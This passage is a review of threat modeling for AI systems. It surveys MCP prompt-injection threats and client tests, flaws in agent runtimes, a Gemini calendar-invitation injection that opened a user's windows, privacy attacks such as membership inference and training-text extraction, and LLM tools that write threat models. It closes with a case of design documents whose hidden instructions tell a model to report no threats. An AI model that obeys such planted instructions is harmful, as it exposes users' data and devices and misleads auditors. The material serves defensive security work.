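Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, divided this arrangement into five components and listed 57 threats:

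| Component | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User's application and client | 10 | A settings file in a downloaded project connects the client to an attacker's server |
| Model | 13 | Prompt injection |
| MCP server | 19 | A trusted server changes its tools after users have accepted them |
| Files, databases and tools | 10 | A tool's description contains malicious instructions |
| Authorization server, which issues access tokens | 5 | Someone intercepts a token and reuses it |

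Of the 57 threats, 22 are tampering, 16 are information disclosure, and only one is repudiation. Huang and colleagues mostly used STRIDE to label threats rather than to find them. They took many from existing lists, including the OWASP top ten, so the totals partly reflect what those lists cover. Repudiation may well deserve more attention, because they could confirm complete activity logs in only one of the seven clients they examined.

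Huang and colleagues also rated the threats with DREAD, adding the five scores for a maximum of 50. Prompt injection scored 50 and malicious tool descriptions 46.5. They gave exposed configuration files only 10, assuming the exposure would affect no users, even though they describe the files as containing access keys and tokens.

The client tests used a server whose tool descriptions contained malicious instructions. All the clients except Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5.

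| Data flow tested | Clients that blocked it | Partial result | Clients that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private files to the tool | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The user's requests to other tools into a log | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| An account number to an outside site, through a disguised link | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| An outside script to the user's computer, where it runs | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Cursor, a code editor, failed all four tests, and no client blocked all four flows. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before giving them to the model, and the other two had only partial checks.

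Much of the protection came from the model refusing to follow the instructions. An analyst using Models-As-Threat-Actors wouldn't count these refusals as a control, because they rely on the component assumed to be hostile. A client that passed only because the model refused might fail with a different model or a more persuasive description.

Some of the results are also hard to compare. Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked the disguised link only because they run in a text terminal, which can't display one. The two clients that ran the outside script were explicitly instructed to, so that result is weaker evidence about hidden instructions.

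User approval may also protect less than a diagram suggests. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed everything they were about to send to a tool, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values, so they could approve sending the contents of a private file without seeing them.

### The code between the model and the computer

Even if the model resists every malicious description, the code around it may have flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits this code in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. The code builds prompts, interprets the model's answers, starts tools, writes to memory and checks permissions. All of it runs with the user's full privileges, so no internal boundary would contain a fault.

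Zhang and colleagues drew a data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and add-ons, and where it contacts the network. At each one they asked:

1. What data under an attacker's control crosses here?
2. What privileged operation follows?
3. Which component stands between the two?

They left out repudiation, which concerns logs, and most denial of service, which an audit of the source code can't observe. The other four STRIDE classes gave them five categories:

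| STRIDE class | Category | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | The program copies a folder's name into the model's instructions without cleaning it |
| Tampering | Tool and add-on execution | The model's output becomes part of a system command |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A tool can reach files outside its own folder |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | The program writes a password to a log |
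| Spoofing | Authentication and authorization | The program acts on a request without checking who sent it |

Tampering takes two forms, which happen in different places and need different checks: untrusted text can alter the prompt, and the model can write a dangerous command. Cleaning a folder's name before it enters the prompt does not stop a dangerous command that the model has already written. An auditor who looked only for flaws in how text enters the prompt would miss flaws in how the agent handles the model's commands.

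They classify missing authorization checks as spoofing instead of elevation of privilege, which is less convincing. Authorization bypass was the most common type of flaw in their data.

That data consisted of 446 flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers had already disclosed. Zhang and colleagues used the earlier 229 to write rules for two code-scanning tools, then tested the rules on the later 217. With the new rules, one scanner's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and the other's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix changed, so these rates are probably too high.

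The scanners then reported 3,473 and 3,756 possible flaws in the current version of OpenClaw. One reviewer checked 25 from each and confirmed that six of the 50 matched the pattern that the rule described, but didn't establish that anyone could exploit those six.

The categories are still useful for deciding where to look. A program might check a permission only after carrying out the action, so the check protects nothing. An analyst who treats the model as an attacker therefore also has to ask whether the surrounding code can withstand that attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this code to an operating system, which has to safely handle any request from a hostile program.

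### Google's Gemini assistants

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assessed the risks to people who use Gemini on the web, on their phones or through Google Assistant. In their attacks, an outsider sent the user an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The text entered the assistant's context window when the user asked about it. One attack followed this route:

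```
Outsider's invitation
        │
        ▼
  Calendar agent
        │
        ▼
   Orchestrator
        │
        ▼
    Home agent ──► Window opens
```

Google had already separated the agents. Only the orchestrator, the central model, could start another agent, and each agent kept its context private. But the calendar agent sent the orchestrator output that included the invitation's title. A placeholder would have kept that title from reaching the orchestrator. The window opened only later in the conversation, when the user thanked the assistant, which shows why NCC Group recommends keeping untrusted text hidden in later turns too.

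Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the highest of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. These are the scores for a typical attack, before and after a set of defenses:

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
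| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a specialist in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (details of the defenses) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's involvement | 2 (an everyday request) | 2 (an everyday request) |
| Average | 2.5, very likely | 1.17, unlikely |

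A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The 14 threats came out like this:

| Risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but 10 out of 14 is 71%. They showed two routes for one of the attacks, and counting these separately would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. The four critical threats were streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, and spreading a worm by email. Nassi and colleagues extrapolated the worm from the email theft and did not demonstrate it.

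Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. The researchers calculated the lower ratings by assuming defenses they had proposed themselves, only some of which resemble Google's, so the ratings don't measure how well Google's fixes worked.

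The calculation is also sensitive to small changes. An attack counts as unlikely if its average is below 1.2, and the new average is 7/6, or about 1.17. If an attacker could prepare in less than a month, the preparation-time score would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 1.33, which counts as moderately likely. All six medium threats would then be rated high.

These defenses only make a successful attack less likely. An attacker who gets past them can still open the window. Google could also limit the impact with what Brauchler calls dynamic capability shifting, in which the application withdraws sensitive tools once untrusted text arrives, much as in David C's rule. After checking the calendar, the user would have to start a new conversation to turn on the lights.

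## Privacy threat modeling with LINDDUN and PLOT4ai

Security threat modeling mostly covers what an attacker could do to a system, while privacy threat modeling also covers what the system could do to the people whose data it handles, even when it works as its owner intended. The best-known method, LINDDUN, comes from KU Leuven in Belgium, and its name is an acronym of seven types of privacy threat. Some of the original categories in PLOT4ai, a deck of cards about AI risks, came from LINDDUN.

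### The seven types on a diagram

Suppose a company that makes insulin pumps fine-tunes a downloaded model on past support conversations and uses it to run a chatbot. The company saves each new conversation for the next round of fine-tuning.

```
Customer ◄──► Chat application ◄──► Model
                     │                ▲
                     ▼                │
             Conversation logs ──► Fine-tuning
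```

*PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) describes several versions of LINDDUN. LINDDUN GO is a card deck of common threats for a quick review. LINDDUN PRO is more thorough and examines each interaction on a data-flow diagram, where an interaction consists of a sender, a data flow and a receiver. LINDDUN originally examined each element separately, like STRIDE-per-element, but this produced duplicate threats and required analysts to rely more on their own experience.

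The chatbot's diagram has seven flows, counting each double arrow as two, so checking every flow for each of the seven types of threat takes 49 checks. The definitions below follow *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026).

| Type | Meaning | In the support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The company combines a customer's chats into a picture of how well they manage their diabetes |
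| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A pump's serial number reveals the name of a customer who hasn't logged in |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to a person | The log proves that a customer ignored a warning, and the company refuses a refund |
| Detecting | Working out from observation that a person is involved | A colleague on the same network sees a connection to the pump company's chat |
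| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, using or sharing too much personal data | The chatbot asks for a date of birth to answer a question about batteries |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information or control | Customers don't know that their chats train a model |
| Non-compliance | Departing from laws, standards or good practice | The company keeps chats for longer than the law allows |

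Each type has a threat tree that divides it into more specific causes, called threat characteristics. The tree starts from a kind of harm, which nobody has to intend, rather than from an attacker's goal as an attack tree does. LINDDUN's developers call the first five types hard privacy threats and the last two soft privacy threats.

### When the owner causes the harm

Only the detecting row of the table involves an outsider. In the other rows, the company that owns the chatbot causes the harm, and encryption or stronger passwords would not prevent it.

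Some security defenses create privacy threats. In STRIDE, repudiation is a threat, and the usual defense is a reliable log. LINDDUN counts that same log as a threat because people sometimes have good reason to want deniability. The pump company may need a record of safety warnings, but it doesn't need to record who asked every embarrassing question.

Trust boundaries also matter less for privacy. A security analyst would probably give little attention to the arrow from the logs to fine-tuning, since both ends belong to the company. But it may be the most important arrow on the diagram for privacy, because that is where a conversation about a broken pump becomes training data.

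A conversational system can also draw information out of people. Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that encourages users to reveal more than it needs by asking them to be more specific or by seeming trustworthy. Its owner may have instructed it to do this, or someone may have tampered with the model. Researchers have evidently paid less attention to this threat than to malicious users. In Liao and colleagues' review of research on generative AI, 13% of papers covered leaks from users to the system, compared with 45% for leaks from the system to users.

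### Threats that require knowledge of models

An analyst who knew nothing about machine learning could have filled in the whole table above. Other threats to the same customers are hard to spot without knowing how models learn:

| Threat | LINDDUN type | What the analyst has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Detecting | Models usually find text from their training data easier to predict |
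| Recovery of training text | Data disclosure | Models can memorize passages and repeat them |
| Invented personal data | Data disclosure | Models can make up plausible facts about real people |
| Incomplete erasure | Unawareness and unintervenability | Deleting a chat from the logs doesn't remove it from the weights |

Membership inference could do harm here by itself, because learning that someone's chats were in the training set could reveal that they have diabetes. One common approach compares how surprising a text is to the original model and to the fine-tuned one:

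score = surprise to the original model − surprise to the fine-tuned model

A high score suggests that the text, or something very like it, was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker needs a good guess at what the customer wrote and, ideally, the model's probability for each word, which a chat window doesn't normally show.

Even a fairly good attack can produce more false alarms than correct results. Suppose an insurer tests whether 10,000 applicants are in a model's training data, and 100 of them are. If the attack catches 60% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it produces 60 correct results and 495 false alarms. The insurer might still turn all 555 people away, so an inaccurate attack can also do harm.

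Researchers often use membership inference to measure how much a model leaks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) questions that practice and sets out conditions under which the attack is a real privacy threat. Attacks on the privacy of training data generally seem less effective in practice than a first reading of the research suggests.

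Recovering training text is the more worrying attack on this chatbot because the attacker doesn't need to know the text beforehand. They could send the opening of a typical support conversation thousands of times, collect the continuations and rank them by how likely they are to be memorized. If the model has memorized a customer's name and address, one of the continuations may contain them.

The company could remove names and serial numbers before fine-tuning, or train with differential privacy to limit how much the model learns from any one record. It could also leave the conversations out of the training data, which would eliminate both threats to them, and have the chatbot look up answers in the pump's manual instead.

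### LINDDUN's own extension for AI

In March 2026, Liao and colleagues, who include LINDDUN's developers at KU Leuven and researchers at Huawei, extended LINDDUN's threat trees to cover generative AI. They first used ordinary LINDDUN on a chatbot that answers employees' questions about vacation and company policies, and found 127 threats. They then used these results and their review of research to add nine threat characteristics and a first set of examples.

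The linking, identifying, non-repudiation and detecting threat categories needed no new characteristics. Two of the nine new characteristics concern data disclosure. One covers data that someone can recover from a model's internal calculations, and the other invented personal data. Two more concern compliance with the EU's AI Act and with AI standards.

The remaining five fall under unawareness and unintervenability. Four deal with people's ability to see, correct or erase training data and invented data, and the fifth is interference with personal decisions. In the researchers' example, the chatbot tells an employee that a vacation is approved and later denies having said so.

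They then tried the extended version on a multi-agent assistant that can book travel, order food and write messages. They found 98 threats and added 36 examples, bringing the total number of examples to 100. Only nine of the threats came from the new characteristics, which they take as support for extending an existing method instead of inventing one. It could also mean that the new characteristics add little, although the first set of examples may have helped identify the other 89 threats. No separate team analyzed the assistant with ordinary LINDDUN, so the results don't show how much the extension helped.

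### PLOT4ai's cards

Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer, published PLOT4ai in 2022 with 86 threats. According to *PLOT4ai*, Agile Stationery's shop page for the printed deck, three of its eight categories were based on LINDDUN GO: identifiability and linkability, unawareness, and non-compliance. The new edition has more than 138 threats, including some for generative AI and agents, according to the summary of a talk, *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025).

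The current categories, listed in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, no longer use LINDDUN's names:

- Data and data governance
- Privacy and data protection
- Bias, fairness and discrimination
- Safety and environmental impact
- Cybersecurity
- Ethics and fundamental rights
- Transparency and accessibility
- Accountability and oversight

Each card in the printed deck has a question on one side and recommendations on the other. The cards also explain the risk, so a team doesn't have to know about an attack beforehand. This invented card shows how the format would work for the pump company:

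| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Could someone find out whether a person's data was used to train the model? |
| Explanation | Models often respond differently to text they have seen, and being in the data may itself be sensitive |
| Recommendations | Remove identifying details, hide the model's probabilities, and test for leaks before release |

The team first asks whose data is in the fine-tuning set and what membership would reveal. The set contains customers' data, and being in it would reveal that a customer probably has diabetes. Next the team asks who can query the model, which is anyone who visits the website. The team would then record membership inference as a threat and decide which recommendations to follow. Hiding the probabilities takes almost no work. Removing identifying details takes more, but it also makes recovered text less harmful.

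Other categories cover risks beyond privacy. Under safety, the team might consider whether the chatbot could give a wrong answer about an insulin dose, and under fairness, whether it gives worse help to customers who write in imperfect English.

The deck doesn't work through a diagram, though, and Liao and colleagues point out that it offers no method for finding threats from a system's design. With LINDDUN, the pump company would examine the arrow between the logs and fine-tuning, and it could then use a card to identify what might go wrong there. The two work well together, and OWASP's free diagram tool, Threat Dragon, supports both.

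### PriMod4AI

In February 2026, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues presented *PriMod4AI*, an attempt to combine the diagram and the knowledge of models automatically. It covers six stages of an AI system's life: data collection, model building, training, deployment, inference (when the model is in use) and monitoring.

The tool has two collections of threats. One contains LINDDUN's threat trees, and the other contains 30 AI-related entries, such as membership inference and the extraction of training data. For each flow on the diagram, the tool does the following:

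1. It takes a description of the sender, the receiver, the data and the life-cycle stage.
2. It retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the two collections.
3. It gives the description and the passages to a language model.
4. The model lists the threats, with a reason, a LINDDUN type and a life-cycle stage for each.

Savaliya and colleagues say that LINDDUN doesn't cover membership inference, whereas Liao and colleagues put it in LINDDUN's detecting category. The attack clearly fits that category's definition, so ordinary LINDDUN lacks only a reminder to look for it.

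They tested the tool on a face authentication system and a self-driving car system, using two language models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 405B. No expert list of correct answers existed, so they compared the results with those of PILLAR, an earlier tool that uses a language model to automate LINDDUN GO and PRO. PILLAR can draw a diagram from a written description and simulate a team of experts discussing LINDDUN GO's cards. For this comparison, PILLAR suggested threats of all seven types for every flow, and a human analyst removed the irrelevant ones.

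| System | Model in PriMod4AI | Average share of the seven types reported per flow | Share of PILLAR's results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | Llama 3.1 | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| Face authentication | GPT-OSS | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| Self-driving car | GPT-OSS | 81.1% | 85.2% |
| Self-driving car | Llama 3.1 | 71.3% | 80.2% |

The paper's summary swaps the two models' scores for face authentication, so those rows follow its flow-by-flow results.

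Much of the agreement in the last column could be due to chance. A tool that picked 82.1% of the types at random would match about 82.1% of PILLAR's results, and PriMod4AI matched 85.0%. The last two columns differ by at most about nine points. The comparison also covers only threat types, so the two tools could agree on "linking" for a flow while describing completely different problems.

PILLAR's filtered results for face authentication included no unawareness threats on any of the eight flows. PriMod4AI reported them on six flows with GPT-OSS and on all eight with Llama. People may well not know what happens to images of their faces, so PriMod4AI's results could be an improvement, but nobody can tell how many of the threats are valid without an expert's list to compare them with.

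Savaliya and colleagues also measured how often the two language models agreed on specific threats. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| System | Observed agreement | Reported κ |
|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | 78.2% | 0.75 |
| Self-driving car | 71.5% | 0.69 |

These values of κ look too high. A model either reports a threat or doesn't, so two models that agree 78.2% of the time would agree at least 47.6% of the time by chance. That limits κ to about 0.58 for face authentication, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.47 for the car. The reported values would be possible only if they were averages of separate calculations, which the paper doesn't mention.

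The rule for matching threats is also loose, since it treats two threats as the same if their names share more than a fifth of their distinct words. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" share two words out of four, so they would count as one threat, although one recovers data and the other copies a model. Even real agreement wouldn't show that the threats were correct, because both models received passages from the same two collections.

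The models differed more on threats specific to AI. GPT-OSS reported 11 kinds for the car and nine for face authentication, while Llama reported seven and five. Savaliya and colleagues note that such threats come from a model's behavior rather than from a particular data flow, yet the tool checks for them one flow at a time. The collection of AI threats also contains near-duplicates and some entries that aren't mainly about privacy, such as writing malicious code. The tool also doesn't suggest defenses.

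PriMod4AI shows that a language model can be prompted to include attacks that ordinary LINDDUN doesn't mention. An analyst would still have to check every result, because the tests don't establish that the model finds the right attacks.

### Whether privacy lists become compliance checklists

A company could easily treat either list as a checklist for satisfying an auditor. The OECD catalog's entry on PLOT4ai highlights its alignment with the EU's privacy law and AI Act, and non-compliance is one of LINDDUN's threat types. The pump company might add a button for deleting old chats and mark erasure as done without changing the model.

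Supporters of privacy threat modeling reply that it can counter this habit. Ballard, Paes and colleagues, at the research organization MITRE, argue that knowing the threats can help organizations replace inadequate compliance programs with ones that manage risks to individuals. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* says that most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. A team that works through LINDDUN at least has to consider the other five threat types.

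Kim Wuyts, who helped develop LINDDUN, and Douglen say in *Unraveling Privacy Threat Modeling Complexity* (2024) that existing lists describe threats well, but that understanding the consequences requires four layers of context: the feature, its ecosystem, the business context and the wider environment. For example, a log of support chats might be fairly harmless at a company that uses it only for repairs, but much less so at one that also sells insurance.

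LINDDUN's developers also admit that their lists give too little guidance on how to address the threats they identify. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found no detailed guidance linking the new AI threats to defenses. Many standard privacy solutions assume that a company holds a record it can show, correct or delete. If a chatbot invents a fact about an employee, a form for correcting stored records only superficially meets the requirement to let people correct their data, because no such record exists and the chatbot may invent the same fact again.

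They propose that guidance should list the conditions under which each defense works, including whether the company controls the training data, the weights or only the prompts, and should make clear when no adequate defense exists. The pump company would then have to record that its delete button removes chats from the logs but not from the model's weights. It would also have to either retrain the model without the deleted chats or accept the residual risk.

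## Language models that write threat models

PriMod4AI and PILLAR use language models to look for privacy threats, and other tools do the same for security threats. A team gives the tool a description, a diagram or the code of its system and gets a list of threats and defenses within minutes. Judging the quality of the list is harder, partly because researchers don't agree on how to evaluate a threat model.

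### From a description to a list of threats

Suppose the town council wants a threat model of its pothole system. A typical tool works roughly like this:

1. The council uploads a diagram or describes the system in a few paragraphs.
2. A language model expands this into components, data flows and trust boundaries.
3. The tool adds a threat list, such as STRIDE or the OWASP top ten, to the model's context window.
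4. The model writes threats that fit the system, sorts them into classes and suggests defenses.
5. Someone at the council checks the result.

ThreatFinderAI looks up threats in fixed catalogs, whereas these tools write new ones for each system. They can describe attacks specific to the council's form and clerk, but some of those attacks may be impossible. The results depend heavily on the initial system description. If the council leaves out that its retrieval system adds past reports to the prompt, the model will probably miss the risk that a stranger's report could expose the neighbors' phone numbers.

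Four tools show the main variations:

| Tool | Input | Source of threat knowledge | Fine-tuning | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE GPT | Description, diagram or code | The model and a short prompt | No | Left to the user |
| ThreatModeling-LLM | Description of a DFD | 40 worked examples from banking | Yes | Experts checked the examples |
| Auspex | Diagram or description | Detailed prompts based on experts' practice | No | Users can edit each stage |
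| ThreMoLIA | DFD and design documents | Retrieved threat lists and earlier threat models | No | Automated checks, then the project's staff |

STRIDE GPT is open source, and researchers often compare their own tools with it. Its prompts do little more than give the model an expert's role and a task. In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built at JPMorgan Chase. Its prompts contain the working methods of the bank's threat modelers. Auspex has the model describe the architecture, pick out its key features and decide which components are in scope before it looks for threats.

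*ThreatModeling-LLM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses small language models fine-tuned to write threat models for banks. The tool also matches each defense to a code in NIST 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool for applications that contain a language model. It would write a new threat model whenever a team adds a component, and the team would review the new threat model at its next session.

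### False alarms and missed threats

A tool can list threats that aren't real, and it can miss threats that are. Researchers measure these errors separately:

precision = valid threats listed / all threats listed

recall = real threats found / all real threats

To measure precision, Crossman and colleagues ran Auspex with GPT-4-Turbo on diagrams of eight real banking systems, then showed each list of threats to the expert who had already modeled that system by hand. The experts called 85 of the 246 threats false positives, so precision was about 65%. They also rated 16 of those 85 as realistic, perhaps because an attack can be realistic in general but impossible in a particular system.

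Crossman and colleagues didn't measure recall, because the experts had worked in such different ways that their threat models couldn't serve as an answer key.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured recall without an expert's list by using two practice applications deliberately built with known flaws. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven flaws, and VulnBank, a mock bank, has 63, including ten in its AI customer support. The researchers gave the applications' diagrams and descriptions, but not the lists of flaws, to ThreMoLIA running on GPT-5 and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules based on STRIDE.

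| Tool and input | AzureGoat | VulnBank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, least documentation | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some added documentation | – | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | – | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, previous two lists combined | – | 58 of 63 |

ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support, but that explains only part of the gap. Of VulnBank's other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA found 48 and Microsoft's tool found 35.

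Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and they didn't count false alarms. Both practice applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of their flaws. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, although a model might still recognize the designs.

The newest score comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which tested STRIDE GPT with GPT-5.3 in August 2026 on a protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. The researchers had already compiled 48 threats to the protocol, using a framework designed for agents. They ran STRIDE GPT once on each of five ways to deploy the protocol, and it listed 124 threats in total. These fully covered 19 of the 48 and partly covered another 13. Two outside annotators agreed that the remaining 16 were valid threats that STRIDE GPT had missed.

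The tool missed only one of nine threats in which someone falsely appears to have authorized a payment, but it missed four of seven concerning accountability, such as records that can't show who approved what. All 124 threats it produced matched something in a catalog the researchers had written themselves, so it apparently invented none, but it also found none they didn't already know about. Another language model, GPT-5.5, proposed the matches, and the researchers checked them.

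*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with people. It compares 56 threat models from six tools, covering two systems that use biometric login, with four baselines representing novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. The prompting method mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability. Newer models might well do better.

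### Consistency between runs

Running one of these tools twice may produce two different lists, but these tests give little idea of how much the lists would differ. Wu and colleagues call STRIDE GPT's results unstable but give no figure. Adamov and colleagues ran each version of their test three times and reported the pooled results, and *Beyond the Mandate* used a single run for each deployment.

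The VulnBank results give a rough idea of how much ThreMoLIA's output can vary. The tool found 54 flaws with one set of documents and 52 with a larger set. Combining the two lists gave 58 flaws, 10 of which were on only one list. Some of that difference may come from the extra documents, though it's odd that the tool found fewer flaws with more documents. Jedrzejewski and colleagues had warned that too much retrieved text could bury important details.

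Running a tool several times and merging the lists is an easy way to find more threats, but it also gives the team more false alarms to sort through.

### How researchers judge quality

Scoring a tool against an expert's list of threats rewards the tool for matching the expert. If it finds a real threat that the expert overlooked, it gets no credit and may lose points because the threat is counted as a false alarm.

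To build the training data for ThreatModeling-LLM, Wu and colleagues took reference threats from Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. GPT then suggested defenses and control codes, which experts checked. After fine-tuning and changes to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73% for both precision and recall on the control codes for ten test systems. Those scores don't measure how many threats it found. A model that reproduced the reference threats perfectly would probably also miss the same flaws as Microsoft's tool, which missed 31 of 70 in the test by Adamov and colleagues.

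Wu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.69, but it isn't clear what the 0.36 refers to. Their summary gives it as the score before any fine-tuning, while their detailed results give it as the score after fine-tuning alone.

Measures of similar wording are even weaker. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 supplied only 23% of the correct control codes, yet its text scored 0.908 for similarity to the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score may mostly reflect that both texts are about bank security.

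Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, compared six models with expert threat models of 100 cloud systems. These are the results for two of them when the prompt included three worked examples:

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning to the experts' text | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| Recall for STRIDE classes | 87.8% | 96.8% |
| Recall for attacker techniques | 40.6% | 49.5% |
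| Recall for types of software weakness | 26.9% | 34.8% |

Claude's text was closer to the experts' text, but GPT-4.1 had better recall on all three threat measures. The 96.8% recall on STRIDE classes is less impressive than it looks, because there are only six classes and a model could get perfect recall by naming all six for every system. Attacker techniques and weakness types come from much longer lists, and even the better model's recall was at most 50% on each.

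*ThreatForest* (2026), a tool that turns a code repository into attack trees, was also weakest at assigning precise labels. Reviewers accepted only 29% of its matches to known attacker techniques. A separate text-matching program made those matches, so a better language model wouldn't necessarily improve them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which tested eight language models on 5G threats, describes answers in which a model named one STRIDE class and then argued for another. A team would have to check such an answer even if the label were right.

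Counting threats has the opposite problem, because a longer list scores higher. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that must write three threats for each STRIDE class, or 18 per run. It would write three repudiation threats even for a system where one would do, and experts had used repudiation least in the case studies chosen for comparison. The tool's threats were also shorter than the experts', with a median of 13 words compared with 21, so they may leave out detail that a developer needs.

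Recall can be gamed in the same way, since adding threats to a list can raise it but never lower it. The length of the list matters because a team has time to read only so many threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that false alarms don't matter much here, because their tool filters out hallucinations and there is no upper limit on the number of valid threats.

Known flaws make a better answer key than one expert's list, although someone still has to decide whether a vaguely worded threat describes a particular flaw. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. A tester changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably, then checks whether it does. For instance, if the council deleted the database from its diagram, the threats to the database should disappear. However, a tool could pass this test and still write useless threats.

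Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, look for three qualities in a threat:

- It points to the design flaw and proposes a defense.
- It explains why the threat matters.
- It fits the system in question.

In one example, STRIDE GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, but this is a defense, and it would suit almost any system with a login. It might still get a high similarity score when compared with an expert's entry about missing logs.

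### Whether a tool can replace the team's analysis

Crossman and colleagues say that a manual threat model takes weeks or months, while Auspex produces one in minutes. That comparison excludes the time needed to check the output. Auspex produced about 31 threats per system, of which about 11 were false alarms. A reviewer who knows the system would still check these much faster than they could write a threat model from scratch.

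Automation also makes it easier to keep a threat model current. Teams often write one during design and never update it, even when they later add a language model or give it new permissions. A tool that rebuilds the threat model from the current diagram could at least draw attention to the change. A small team with no security specialist may have no realistic alternative to automation. The developers of the German email system learned about threats they would have missed, even though the methods behind the list had large gaps.

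The main argument against relying on these tools is that much of the value of threat modeling comes from doing it. Shostack tells of a student in one of his courses who called a diagram made by a language model "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter. To draw a boundary, a person has to decide who can write to each part of the system and whether to believe them. It is harder to notice that this decision is missing from a finished diagram.

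Threat modeling also gets developers, architects and security staff to talk to each other, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues list among its benefits. In the earlier hospital example, security staff and data scientists needed to find out which of them was handling prompt injection, and they couldn't have learned that from a generated list of threats.

The experts who tested Auspex mostly agreed that it improved their work. But each of them had already modeled the system by hand, so they could more easily reject the 85 false alarms. Crossman and colleagues suggest that Auspex could also teach beginners, who would find those errors much harder to spot. None of these studies tested whether teams that used a tool made better design decisions than teams that didn't.

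Practitioners also seem cautious, although the survey evidence comes from a vendor. In March 2026, Hanover Research surveyed 250 people for ThreatModeler, which sells a threat modeling platform. In ThreatModeler's *From Prompt to Proof* (2026), 32% of respondents trusted AI-assisted threat modeling a lot or completely, and 53.2% trusted it somewhat. For safety-critical or regulated applications, only 16.8% trusted it a lot or completely. Among organizations that already used AI in manual or in-house threat modeling, 50.5% said the output still needed too much human checking.

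ThreatModeler, which sells a governed platform, concludes that companies need one rather than a chatbot and a prompt. Nearly 94% of the survey respondents already used a purchased platform, so their opinions may not be typical of software companies.

On this evidence, a team should draw its own diagram and write its own first list before it runs a tool. Two lists from ThreMoLIA each included system flaws that were missing from the other, and a list from people who know the system could add more. A team that reads the generated list first may just edit it and never ask what is missing.

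### Hidden instructions in design documents

A threat-modeling tool that reads design documents is an LLM application with untrusted input. A contractor may have written part of the design, and a code repository often contains files copied from other projects. Any of this text could tell language models that an audit has already covered the payment component and to report no threats to it. If the model follows that instruction, the team gets a shorter list of threats and could easily conclude that the design is safer than it is.

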